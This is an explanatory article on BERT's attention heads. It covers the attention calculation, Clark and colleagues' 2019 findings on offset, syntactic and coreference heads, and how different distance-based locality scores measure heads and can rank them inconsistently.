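# Local and distant attention in BERT's heads, and what distance-based locality scores reveal about head function

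## BERT, attention heads and the meaning of a locality score

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google introduced in 2018. It turns text into vectors, or lists of numbers, which other programs use to classify sentences or find answers to questions. BERT is a transformer, the same broad type of neural network as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Inside a transformer, units called attention heads carry information from one word to another.

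Since 2019, researchers have tried to work out what BERT's individual heads do, often by looking at where their attention falls. Some heads attend mostly to the neighbouring word, and others spread their attention over the whole passage. A locality score gives each head a single number for how near its attention falls.

### BERT's layout and training

BERT first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Many words are a single token, but others are split into several. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word. A distance of three tokens can therefore be only two words.

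*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all, and represents every token as a vector of 768 numbers. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each layer revises the vectors from the layer below.

Every BERT input contains two kinds of special token. [CLS] comes at the start and [SEP] follows each segment of text, so the input for a pair of passages is [CLS], first passage, [SEP], second passage, [SEP]. Heads can attend to these tokens just as they attend to words, and any measure of distance includes them unless the researcher excludes them.

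BERT learned two tasks from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. In the first, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them behind a mask symbol, and has the model predict the originals. Given "my dog is" and a mask, the model should favour words like "hairy". In the second, the model uses the final vector at [CLS] to judge whether two passages are consecutive. For example, "he bought a gallon of milk" plausibly follows "the man went to the store", but a sentence about penguins does not. Neither task explicitly teaches grammar or specifies what a particular head should do.

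Attention by itself does not take word order into account, so BERT adds a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Without these position vectors, no head could identify the previous token.

### One head, step by step

The calculation inside a head comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. A head receives one vector per token and multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. In BERT-base, each of these has 64 numbers because the model's 768 dimensions are divided equally among 12 heads. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together determine how strongly $i$ attends to $j$. The value of $j$ is the information that $i$ receives from it.

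$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The fraction on the left is the softmax function. Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the attention weights from each token sum to 1. The factor $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large dot products would make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from. The output $o_i$ is an average of the value vectors, weighted by attention.

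This example uses the sentence "she fed the cat", without the special tokens, and queries and keys of only four numbers each. The query of "cat" is (2, 1, 0, 0), and its attention is calculated as follows.

| Attended token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| fed | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
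| the | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to about 26.5, and each weight is a token's share of that total. A dot product three times as large gives a weight more than seven times as large, so the softmax lets a head concentrate on one position. If the four value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), the output for "cat" is about (0.90, 1.72), close to the value vector of "the".

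As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, another learned matrix maps that output back to full length, and the layer adds the contributions of all its heads to the existing vector for "cat". An attention weight is only the share of attention a token receives, so the size of the token's contribution also depends on its value vector and that last matrix. A token with a weight of 0.76 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is nearly zero.

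Repeating the calculation for the other three tokens, with made-up queries, might give this attention map:

| Attending token | she | fed | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| fed | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| cat | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Each row contains the attention weights from one token and sums to 1. The large weights lie one step to the left of the diagonal, so this head attends mostly to the previous token. "She" has no previous token here, but the softmax still makes its weights sum to 1, so it must attend to itself or to later tokens.

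All sixteen cells are in use because BERT attends in both directions. For example, "fed" can attend to "cat", which comes later. GPT-style models produce text from left to right and allow each token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a model learning to predict the next word must not have access to that word. They set the dot products with later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights zero.

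If the toy head could attend only to the current and earlier words, as in a GPT-style model, every weight above the diagonal would be zero and the remaining weights in each row would be rescaled to sum to 1. The weight from "fed" to "she" would rise from 0.80 to 0.91, and the weight from "the" to "fed" from 0.82 to 0.86, even with the same queries and keys. Locality scores from BERT and a GPT-style model are therefore not directly comparable.

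### Offsets and locality scores

The offset is the signed distance from the attending token to the attended one. It is -1 from "cat" to "the", -2 from "cat" to "fed", and +2 from "fed" to "cat". An offset head puts most of its attention on one fixed offset, as the toy head does at -1. Heads that attend mostly to the next token, at +1, can exist in BERT but not in a GPT-style model.

A locality score is any single number that measures how close a head's attention stays to the attending token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, averages the weight on the previous token, which gives 0.79 for the toy head. *BOSCH* (2026), a paper on choosing heads for a shorter attention span, uses the share of attention that falls within a set window. The average distance between attending and attended tokens could also serve as a score, with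 a low number meaning a local head. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) criticizes studies of BERT for having no common scoring function or threshold for calling a head local, so "local head" can mean different things in two papers.

### Three meanings of "what a head does"

A head's function, in the plainest sense, is where it attends. The attention map shows this without any grammatical analysis. A locality score summarizes the map, so this is the only sense of function that the score measures directly.

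People who discuss a head's function often mean the linguistic relation it follows. Linguists describe a sentence as a set of links between pairs of words, called dependency relations. In the example, "she" is the subject of "fed", "cat" is its direct object, and "the" is the determiner of "cat". To test a head, researchers count how often its largest weight falls on the correct linked word in text that linguists have annotated.

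The toy head would do fairly well on such a test. Two of its three previous-token pairs, "fed" with "she" and "cat" with "the", are real dependency relations, but it finds them by position alone. If the object were "the hungry cat", the head would presumably attend from "cat" to "hungry", whereas a head that followed determiners would still attend to "the". For this reason, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared heads with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at one set distance.

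The third meaning is causal: what the model loses without the head. Here researchers remove the head or overwrite its output, which is called ablation, and measure the damage. Barez and colleagues express the result as a necessity score,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance after ablation}}{\text{performance before ablation}}$$

so that a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% gives 0.25. They advise comparing this with the effect of ablating random components of the same size, because removing almost anything may do some harm. A small drop is also hard to interpret. Models often have redundant pathways, and a second head may be able to do the same job. And the score always belongs to a particular task, so a head can be dispensable for one and necessary for another.

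These meanings diverge in real models. Barez and colleagues describe a case that Elhage and colleagues discovered in a small two-layer transformer. Suppose the text runs A B C A B and the model has to predict the next token. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token, which copies information about the first B to the position of C. In the second layer, another head, known as an induction head, attends from the second B to the position with that information and retrieves C.

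The first head's attention pattern is about as local as possible. It lets a later head find a repeated sequence, and the earlier occurrence could be much further back than in this example. The first head's attention map alone would not reveal that role. Trott similarly cautions, about the previous-token score, that the attention pattern is necessary for calling a head a previous-token head but not sufficient to establish its function.

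Conversely, a head may have learned a syntactic relation even if the model does not always use that head in a given task. Clark and colleagues still regard this as an important finding because they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and a failed ablation test does not refute it. Some apparent disagreements about heads are probably about which of the three meanings is intended.

### Repeatable and valid

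Social scientists approach this sort of problem by separating a construct, the thing a researcher wants to know about, from the measurement that stands in for it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the difference with a person's height. Ruler measurements vary a little because someone tilts the ruler or misreads a mark, but if the ruler is unbiased, their average approaches the true height. On dating websites, people tend to overstate their height, men more than women. Averaging these heights doesn't remove the error, and someone who adds five centimetres on every profile reports a consistent but incorrect height.

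Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, call a measure reliable to the extent that it resists random error, and valid to the extent that differences in the score correspond to differences in the construct. They add that validity, strictly, belongs to an interpretation of a measurement and not to the measuring tool. A locality score of 0.79 can therefore be a valid measure of where a head attends but a poor measure of which relation it follows or how much the model depends on that head.

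Researchers can test whether a locality score is repeatable by changing the text, switching to another reasonable formula, or training the model again from a different random start. Running the same model on the same text again shows very little, since the weights are fixed and the calculation gives the same answer. Trott reports that heads behaved very consistently across ten different stories.

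Retraining is a harder test. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) is about whether two teams that trained the same architecture on the same data would end up with the same heads. This is hard to determine partly because head numbers are arbitrary. The third head of layer 5 in one training run need not correspond to the third head of layer 5 in the next, so researchers have to match heads by their behaviour before they can compare them.

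Repeatability matters because random error weakens the correlation between a measure and everything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes, for psychological tests on language models, that unreliable measurement limits the validity any study can demonstrate. Similarly, a locality score that varied widely from text to text could not show a strong link with function even if the link existed. But a repeatable score doesn't establish function, since the toy head could score 0.79 on every text without being a head for determiners. Barez and colleagues therefore treat stability and causal validity as separate tests, with ablation among the methods for the second.

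How much can we learn from a locality score about the relation a head follows, or about what the model would lose without that head? If the score stays the same on new text or after retraining, is that evidence about the head's function, or only about where it attends?

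## What Clark and colleagues found in BERT's 144 heads

Clark and colleagues presented their survey of BERT's heads at a workshop in Florence in August 2019, and several later studies use its methods. They ran 1,000 random Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and recorded the attention map of every head. Each passage was two consecutive paragraphs, cut to at most 128 tokens including the usual special tokens. They masked no words, although BERT is trained on text with masked words.

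With passages this short, no head could attend to anything more than 127 tokens away, so "distant" attention here spans a few sentences at most. The paper labels each head by layer and number within the layer, so head 8-10 is the tenth head of layer 8.

### The previous, current and next token

For each head, Clark and colleagues computed the average attention from a token to itself, to the previous token and to the next token. Most heads put little attention on the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than 50% of their attention on the previous token. Five others put more than 50% on the next token: two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6.

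A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would give each less than 1%, so putting more than half on a single neighbour is a very strong pattern. These nine offset heads make up only about 6% of the 144, and six of them are in the first four layers.

The count of nine covers only heads that reach the 50% mark at a single offset, so it is not the number of local heads in BERT. A head that put 30% of its attention on each of the three preceding tokens would be very local by any ordinary standard but would miss that mark, while a head with 55% on the previous token and the rest scattered across the passage would pass. The figures for the three offsets also don't show how the other 135 heads divide their attention between, say, the nearest ten tokens and everything beyond.

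Clark and colleagues don't give a general score for near versus far attention. They don't calculate an average distance or the share of attention within a window, and they don't rank heads from local to distant. *BOSCH* nevertheless credits them with measuring "how much mass fell on nearby versus distant tokens", and derives its own locality score from that description. That score may be a sensible extension of the 2019 work, but the 2019 evidence does not validate it.

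### Broad and narrow attention

Clark and colleagues also measured how widely each head spreads its attention, using entropy. For the attention from token $i$, this is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. Entropy is zero when one token receives all the attention, and its maximum is $\ln n$, when all $n$ tokens receive the same amount. For 128 tokens the maximum is about 4.85 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. In the toy head from the previous section, the attention weights from "cat" were 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10. Their entropy is 0.80 nats, about the same as an even split between two tokens.

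Some of BERT's heads, especially in the lower layers, have very high entropy. They typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention, so their output is close to a plain average of the value vectors in the passage. Clark and colleagues call this a "bag of vectors" because the average keeps the passage's contents but loses most of its word order.

They also calculated the entropy of attention from [CLS] alone. In most layers it was close to the overall average, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, equivalent to about 49 equally weighted tokens. This fits BERT's training, which uses the [CLS] vector to judge whether two passages are consecutive, a task that presumably requires information from the whole input.

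Breadth is easy to confuse with distance, but entropy measures only breadth. Entropy is zero whether a head always attends to the previous token or always attends to the token 50 places back. It is 1.61 nats whether a head divides its attention evenly among the five nearest tokens or among five tokens at the far end of the passage. Broad heads usually score as distant on a locality measure, but only because most of a passage is far from any given token. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens has an average distance of about 43 tokens, even though it doesn't favor tokens at that distance.

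### Separators and the no-op hypothesis

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly over a passage of 128 tokens, [SEP], which occurs twice, would receive 1/64 of it, or about 1.6%. Heads in the early layers often favour [CLS] instead, and heads in the deepest layers favour full stops and commas. Many heads give these few kinds of token more than half of their attention.

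Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT may treat these tokens differently because they appear so reliably. Every input contains [CLS] and [SEP], and training never masks them. Full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". The uncased version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case, has a similar pattern, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run.

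Clark and colleagues considered two explanations for the attention to [SEP]. One was that [SEP] collects information about the whole segment, which other heads can then read from a single place. If so, heads should attend broadly from [SEP] to the words of the segment, but more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] goes to itself and the other [SEP].

Clark and colleagues prefer the explanation that [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Because the weights from each token must sum to 1, a head can't switch off when it has nothing to contribute, but it can attend to a token whose value vector has little effect. Head 8-10 seems to do this. It attends from a direct object to its verb, as from "cat" to "fed" in "she fed the cat". Words that are not nouns can't be direct objects, and the head mostly attends from them to [SEP].

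Clark and colleagues tested the idea using gradients, which measure how quickly an output changes when one number inside the model changes slightly. They calculated the size of the gradient of the loss, which is the model's error at predicting masked words, with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small. They conclude that attending a little more or less to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's predictions.

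The algebra shows what a small gradient means here. Since the head's output $o_i$ is the sum of the value vectors $v_j$ weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient with respect to attention on [SEP] is close to zero if the value vector at [SEP] is short, or if it points in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. In either case, a head could put surplus attention on [SEP] with little effect on the prediction.

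The small gradients are decent evidence for the no-op reading but don't prove it, and Clark and colleagues present it as speculation. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict what happens when 50% of a head's attention moves. It also measures the effect of changing one weight alone, but in a real head, attention taken away from [SEP] has to go to other tokens, whose value vectors may matter a great deal. The small gradients therefore support the claim that [SEP] itself contributes little, but they don't show that a head would work just as well if it attended to something else. Later studies examined the value vectors directly.

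Attention to [SEP] complicates locality measurements because the distance to [SEP] depends on where the paragraph ends. If head 8-10 attends from an adverb to a [SEP] 60 tokens away, a distance-based score counts this as long-range attention, but on the no-op reading the head is idle.

### Each head as a classifier

So far the results concern where attention falls. To find out whether heads follow grammatical relations, Clark and colleagues used newspaper sentences from the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a collection annotated with the grammatical structure of each sentence. In each dependency relation, one word governs the other, its dependent, as "fed" governs its object "cat". (Linguists call the governing word the head, which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

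The annotations apply to whole words, but BERT splits about 8% of the words in this data into several tokens. Clark and colleagues therefore converted the token-level attention maps to word-level maps. They summed the weights to the parts of a split word and averaged the weights from its parts. For example, if the weight from "cat" is 0.2 to "flight" and 0.1 to "##less", its weight to "flightless" is 0.3. The weights from each word still sum to 1.

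They then used each head as a classifier with no further training, taking the word with the largest weight as its prediction. They tested each head in both directions, from the dependent to the governing word and the reverse, which gives 288 scores per relation. They reported the best head for each relation. Because they ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when choosing the prediction, a head could put 90% of its attention on [SEP] and still count as correct if the right word had the largest weight among the rest. They report, though, that leaving out the special tokens made little difference for most heads.

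As the toy head showed, a head can do well on such a test by position alone. For each relation, the fixed-offset baseline uses the single offset that gives the most correct answers.

An example from a puzzle in NACLO (2020), a computational linguistics contest, shows how head 8-10 differs from a fixed-offset rule. In the example sentence, the head connects three direct objects to their verbs: word 4 ("sister") to word 2 ("see"), word 9 ("me") to word 8 ("see" again), and word 16 ("book") to word 13 ("reading"). The offsets are -2, -1 and -3, so a fixed offset could get only one of them right.

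Here are ten of the relations that Clark and colleagues tested, sorted by the best head's margin over the baseline. The illustrative examples give the dependent first, and the offsets run from the dependent to the governing word.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Best offset | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | cat, fed | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | -2 | 46.8 |
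| Determiner | the, cat | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | +1 | 42.6 |
| Passive auxiliary | was, fed | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | +1 | 42.0 |
| Object of a preposition | mat, on | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | -2 | 41.7 |
| Possessive | her, cat | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 | +1 | 32.8 |
| Subject | she, fed | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | +1 | 13.0 |
| Verb particle | up, gave | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | -1 | 7.7 |
| Adjective | hungry, cat | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | +1 | 7.3 |
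| Preposition | on, sat | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 | -1 | 4.9 |
| Noun modifying a noun | cat, food | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | +1 | 0.2 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. The best head for noun modifiers is right 70.4% of the time, compared with 58.5% for subjects, but always picking the next word is right 70.2% of the time, so there is no reason to credit that head with knowledge of noun modifiers. By contrast, the best heads for determiners and direct objects are right about twice as often as any fixed offset, so they must be responding to something besides position.

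McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, call a head syntactic only if it beats the baseline by at least 10 points. By that standard, Clark and colleagues found a specialized head for eight of the 14 relations in their table. In the newer model Llama 2, the rule excluded a head for adverbs that scored 63.97% against a baseline of 61.74%. But a threshold in points is hard to meet for relations between words that are nearly always adjacent. For verb particles, the baseline is wrong only 8.6% of the time, so a gain of 10 points was impossible, even though head 6-7 is wrong only 0.9% of the time.

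Beating the baseline, which uses a single fixed distance, shows that a head's attention depends on the words as well as their positions. It doesn't show how much grammar the head follows. A head could beat the baseline comfortably with a cruder rule, such as attending from each determiner to the nearest noun on its right. That rule would work for "the hungry cat" but fail for "the cat food", where "food" governs "the".

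The possessive score for head 7-6 comes with a caveat, because Clark and colleagues adjusted the scoring to suit the head. In a phrase like "the dog's tail", the annotators link "dog" to "tail", whereas the head links "'s" to "tail". Clark and colleagues counted the head's link as correct. They reasonably see such disagreements as a sign that BERT learned these patterns from raw text and did not copy a human scheme.

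No single head identifies grammatical relations well overall. The usual measure is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which a parser picks the correct governing word, regardless of the type of relation. The best head, 7-6, scores 34.5, compared with 26.3 for always picking the next word.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) found similar results in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, where they applied nearly the same test to BERT-large with different texts and a different annotation scheme. Their best heads scored 86.4% for objects against a positional baseline of 40.5%, and 96.3% for determiners against 56.7%. For adjectives, the margin was again small, at 84.0% against 78.7%. A BERT-large with random weights scored only about 11% to 13% on these three relations, so the patterns come from training and not from the architecture.

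McGee and colleagues later found 86.47% for direct objects in BERT-base, against a baseline of 39.78%. They call the head 7-9, which is presumably head 8-10 counted from zero. They appear to have measured the same head in the same published model, so the agreement is to be expected. The result from BERT-large is better evidence that training tends to produce such heads, because that model has different weights.

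McGee and colleagues later tested whether these heads respond to grammar alone. They compared sentences like "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" with "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor", which has the same grammar but is implausible. BERT's direct-object head attended less strongly from the last noun to "showed" in the implausible sentences, and the best heads for three of the other five relations they tested showed the same effect. "Direct-object head" is therefore a good description of what head 8-10 usually attends to, but plausibility also affects its attention.

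### A head for coreference

Coreference often links words that are further apart than those joined by grammatical relations, which are mostly fairly close together. Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same thing, like "Marie Curie" and a later "she", and the earlier one is the antecedent. Clark and colleagues tested BERT's heads for coreference on documents from a standard coreference dataset, cut to 128 tokens. For each expression with an antecedent, they checked whether a head attends most from the expression's main word to the main word of one of its antecedents.

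| Method | All (%) | Pronouns (%) | Proper names (%) | Other noun phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other expression | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Hand-written rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

Head 5-4 picks a correct antecedent 65% of the time, compared with 27% for a baseline that always picks the nearest candidate. The baseline serves the same purpose as the fixed offset did for grammar. The head does nearly as well as a system of hand-written rules that looks first for an exact match, then for a match of the main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person. A neural system built for the task around the same time scored 83%, but on whole documents, so the comparison is rough.

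The last column is probably the most informative. For noun phrases that are neither pronouns nor names, head 5-4 scores 18 points higher than matching the main word does. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms, which would mean that it selects words by their content, more or less regardless of distance. A locality score would measure only how far away the antecedents were.

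### What the heads know together

If each head covers one or two relations, the model's knowledge of grammar must be spread over many of them. Clark and colleagues tried to measure the total with a probe, a small classifier that they trained on top of BERT while leaving BERT itself unchanged. The simpler version uses only attention weights:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \left( w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji} \right)\right)$$

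Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ governs word $j$, and $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$. The learned numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$ weight each head's attention in each direction. Suppose the probe uses only one head, with a learned weight of 5, and that head's attention weight is 0.7 from "the" to "cat" and 0.1 from "the" to "fed". The exponents are 3.5 and 0.5, so the probe assigns "cat" about 20 times the probability it assigns "fed" of governing "the".

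A second version of the probe weights each head according to the two words involved, which it represents with GloVe vectors. These are an older kind of word vector that stays the same in every sentence. If the words are "the" and "cat", the probe can learn to rely on head 8-11, which is good at determiners, and to ignore that head for other kinds of word pairs.

| Method | UAS |
|---|---|
| Always pick the next word | 26 |
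| Attention from a mostly random BERT, with word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and distances, no attention | 58 |
| Attention alone | 61 |
| Attention with word vectors | 77 |

Clark and colleagues take the main result, the score of 77, to mean that BERT's attention maps contain a fairly thorough representation of English syntax. The other rows qualify that a little. A small network given only the two words and the distance between them reaches 58, and attention alone reaches 61. Some of that 61 may well come from position, since offset heads directly indicate which words are neighbours. But a probe given both attention and the words reaches 77, well above the 58 for words and distances, and the attention of the mostly random BERT is almost useless, so the trained heads do supply a good deal of information that words and distances don't.

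The pattern is similar in Chinese. *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?* (2023) reports about 68% on each of two datasets for attention with word vectors, 52% and 54% for attention alone, and 45% and 46% for word vectors with distances.

Clark and colleagues also compared their score of 77 with the 80 reported for an earlier probe that used BERT's vectors instead of its attention. They infer that the vectors hold little syntactic information beyond what is in the attention maps. That seems too strong because, as they acknowledge, the earlier probe used a single layer and received credit for linking the right words in either direction. Htut and colleagues got weaker results when they built whole sentence trees from one head at a time, without training a probe. The trees were hardly better than a chain linking each word to the next. They concluded that BERT has specialist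 heads but no generalist head, and that attention weights may reveal only part of what the model has learned. The two results are compatible because a trained combination of all 144 heads can recover sentence structure that no single head captures.

A probe can also extract information that the model never uses. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that finding syntactic attention in a finished model is weak evidence that it matters, because it could be a side effect of training. They trained BERT-base models from scratch and tracked how well the best heads recovered grammatical relations. This ability appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

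In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues penalized attention between grammatically linked words throughout training, and the models never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. But encouraging such attention didn't help in the long run, and suppressing it for just the first 3,000 steps produced a better model for a while. They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for learning grammar but competes with other useful strategies. These results go well beyond what Clark and colleagues could show, but they still don't separate the effect of syntax from that of nearness. Many linked words are adjacent, so penalizing attention between them partly penalizes local attention.

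### Which heads resemble each other

Finally, Clark and colleagues compared the heads with one another. For each token, they measured how much two heads' attention differs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of attention weights and $M$ is their average, then

$$JS(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

For each token, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two heads' attention is zero if the heads attend identically, and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if they attend to entirely different tokens. Clark and colleagues added these divergences over all tokens to get a distance between the two heads. They then placed all 144 heads on a flat map, matching these distances as closely as possible.

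The heads formed several clear clusters, many of which matched behaviours described above. Heads in the same layer also tended to lie close together. This somewhat surprised Clark and colleagues, because other researchers had found in 2018 that training heads to behave differently from one another could improve machine translation. They suggest attention dropout as one explanation. This training technique sets some attention weights to zero at random, so the model may benefit from having spare heads that do similar work.

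Attention to [SEP] could also account for part of the resemblance. If two heads both give [SEP] 90% of their attention from some word and give the remaining 10% to different words, their divergence is only 0.07, a tenth of the maximum, even if one follows direct objects and the other determiners. In layers 6 to 10, where [SEP] takes more than half of all attention, heads with different functions could easily appear close together on the map.

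The clusters don't sort heads by locality. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how much attention two heads give each token, without accounting for the distance between tokens. A head that attends only to the previous token is therefore as far from a head that attends only two tokens back as from one that attends only 50 tokens back. The software that Clark and colleagues released, *attention analysis*, calculates these divergences in a script named "head_distances.py", where "distances" refers to the differences between pairs of heads and not to how far each head attends.

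## How locality scores are calculated and what they leave out

Clark and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives the previous and next tokens, but ranking all 144 heads from local to distant requires a single score per head. Researchers have calculated at least four such scores from attention maps, and these can rank the same heads in opposite orders.

### Four formulas

The most direct score is the mean attention distance. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, calculated it for GPT-2 small, an early GPT-style model that has 12 layers of 12 heads, like BERT-base. For a collection of sentences $X$,

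$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

The score is the average distance between tokens, weighted by the attention between them, so a low score means a local head. BERT attends in both directions, so $j$ runs over all tokens and the distance is $|i-j|$. The toy head from "she fed the cat" has a mean distance of 0.94. Vig and Belinkov used the full attention maps of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, which averaged 27.7 tokens, and excluded attention to the first token of each sentence.

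Window mass is the share of attention that falls within a set distance. *BOSCH* calculates it in two steps, first sorting all of a head's attention by distance $d$ and then adding up the part inside a window of $W$ tokens:

$$p(d) = \frac{\sum_{x,i} \alpha_{i,\,i-d}(x)}{\sum_{u \ge 0} \sum_{x,i} \alpha_{i,\,i-u}(x)} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{window}} = \sum_{d=0}^{W-1} p(d)$$

A high score means a local head. The sum starts at distance zero, so a token's attention to itself counts as local. The window in *BOSCH* is 1,024 tokens, far longer than any passage in the early BERT studies. Mean distance, $\sum_d d\,p(d)$, and window mass both summarize the same histogram $p(d)$.

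*BOSCH* also tests a score based on peak lag, which uses only one row of each attention map. The test texts are "needle in a haystack" examples, in which a program hides a random fact in a long text and the model has to retrieve it. If $t$ is the last token of the answer, then

$$\lambda(x) = t - \arg\max_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}(x) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{peak}} = 1 - \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{median}_x\,\lambda(x)}{W}\right)$$

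The peak lag $\lambda$ is the distance to the token that receives the most attention. With a window of 1,024, a median lag of 256 gives a score of 0.75, and any median of 1,024 or more gives zero. The score does not depend on the size of the peak, so a top token with 3% of the attention counts as much as one with 99%.

The last score counts how often a head's strongest attention falls on a neighbour. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French. They looked at the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence and, like BERT, attends in both directions. Their rule amounts to calculating, for each offset $r$ and a total of $N$ tokens,

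$$f_r = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j \alpha_{ij} = i + r\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the strongest attention from token $i$ falls at offset $r$ and 0 otherwise. They call a head positional if $f_r$ is at least 0.9 for some single offset, which in practice was always -1 or +1.

Small changes of wording can turn this rule into a different test. In one place, *The heads hypothesis* says the rule requires 90% of a head's attention to lie in a small neighbourhood. In another, it says the head's strongest attention must fall on either adjacent token 90% of the time. A head that attended fully to the previous token half the time and to the next token the other half would pass both versions but fail the original, because neither position gets the strongest attention 90% of the time. The heads that Voita and colleagues labelled positional were clear cases, with an average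 maximum weight above 0.8.

### Three heads with the same average

Consider three heads in a long text, each attending only backwards. Head A puts all its attention on the token 20 places back. Head B puts 0.8 on the previous token and 0.2 on the token 96 places back. Head C spreads its attention evenly over distances 0 to 40. (Tokens near the start of the text, which have too few predecessors, don't matter much here.)

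| Score | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention distance | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mass within 5 tokens | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Mass within 20 tokens | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Mass within 1,023 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak lag | 20 | 1 | tied, 0 to 40 |
| Share of tokens with strongest attention on a neighbour | 0 | 1 | depends on ties |

The heads all have the same mean distance, but no two behave similarly. Head B's mean is 20 only because a fifth of its attention goes to tokens 96 positions away ($0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 96 = 20$), and it never attends to a token 20 positions away.

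Window mass separates the heads, but their ranking depends on the window size. Head B is the most local with a window of 5 tokens, and head A is the most local with a window of 20. Head A goes from least to most local when the window grows from 19 tokens to 20, though its behaviour doesn't change. With the window from *BOSCH*, which covers distances up to 1,023, all three heads score as perfectly local.

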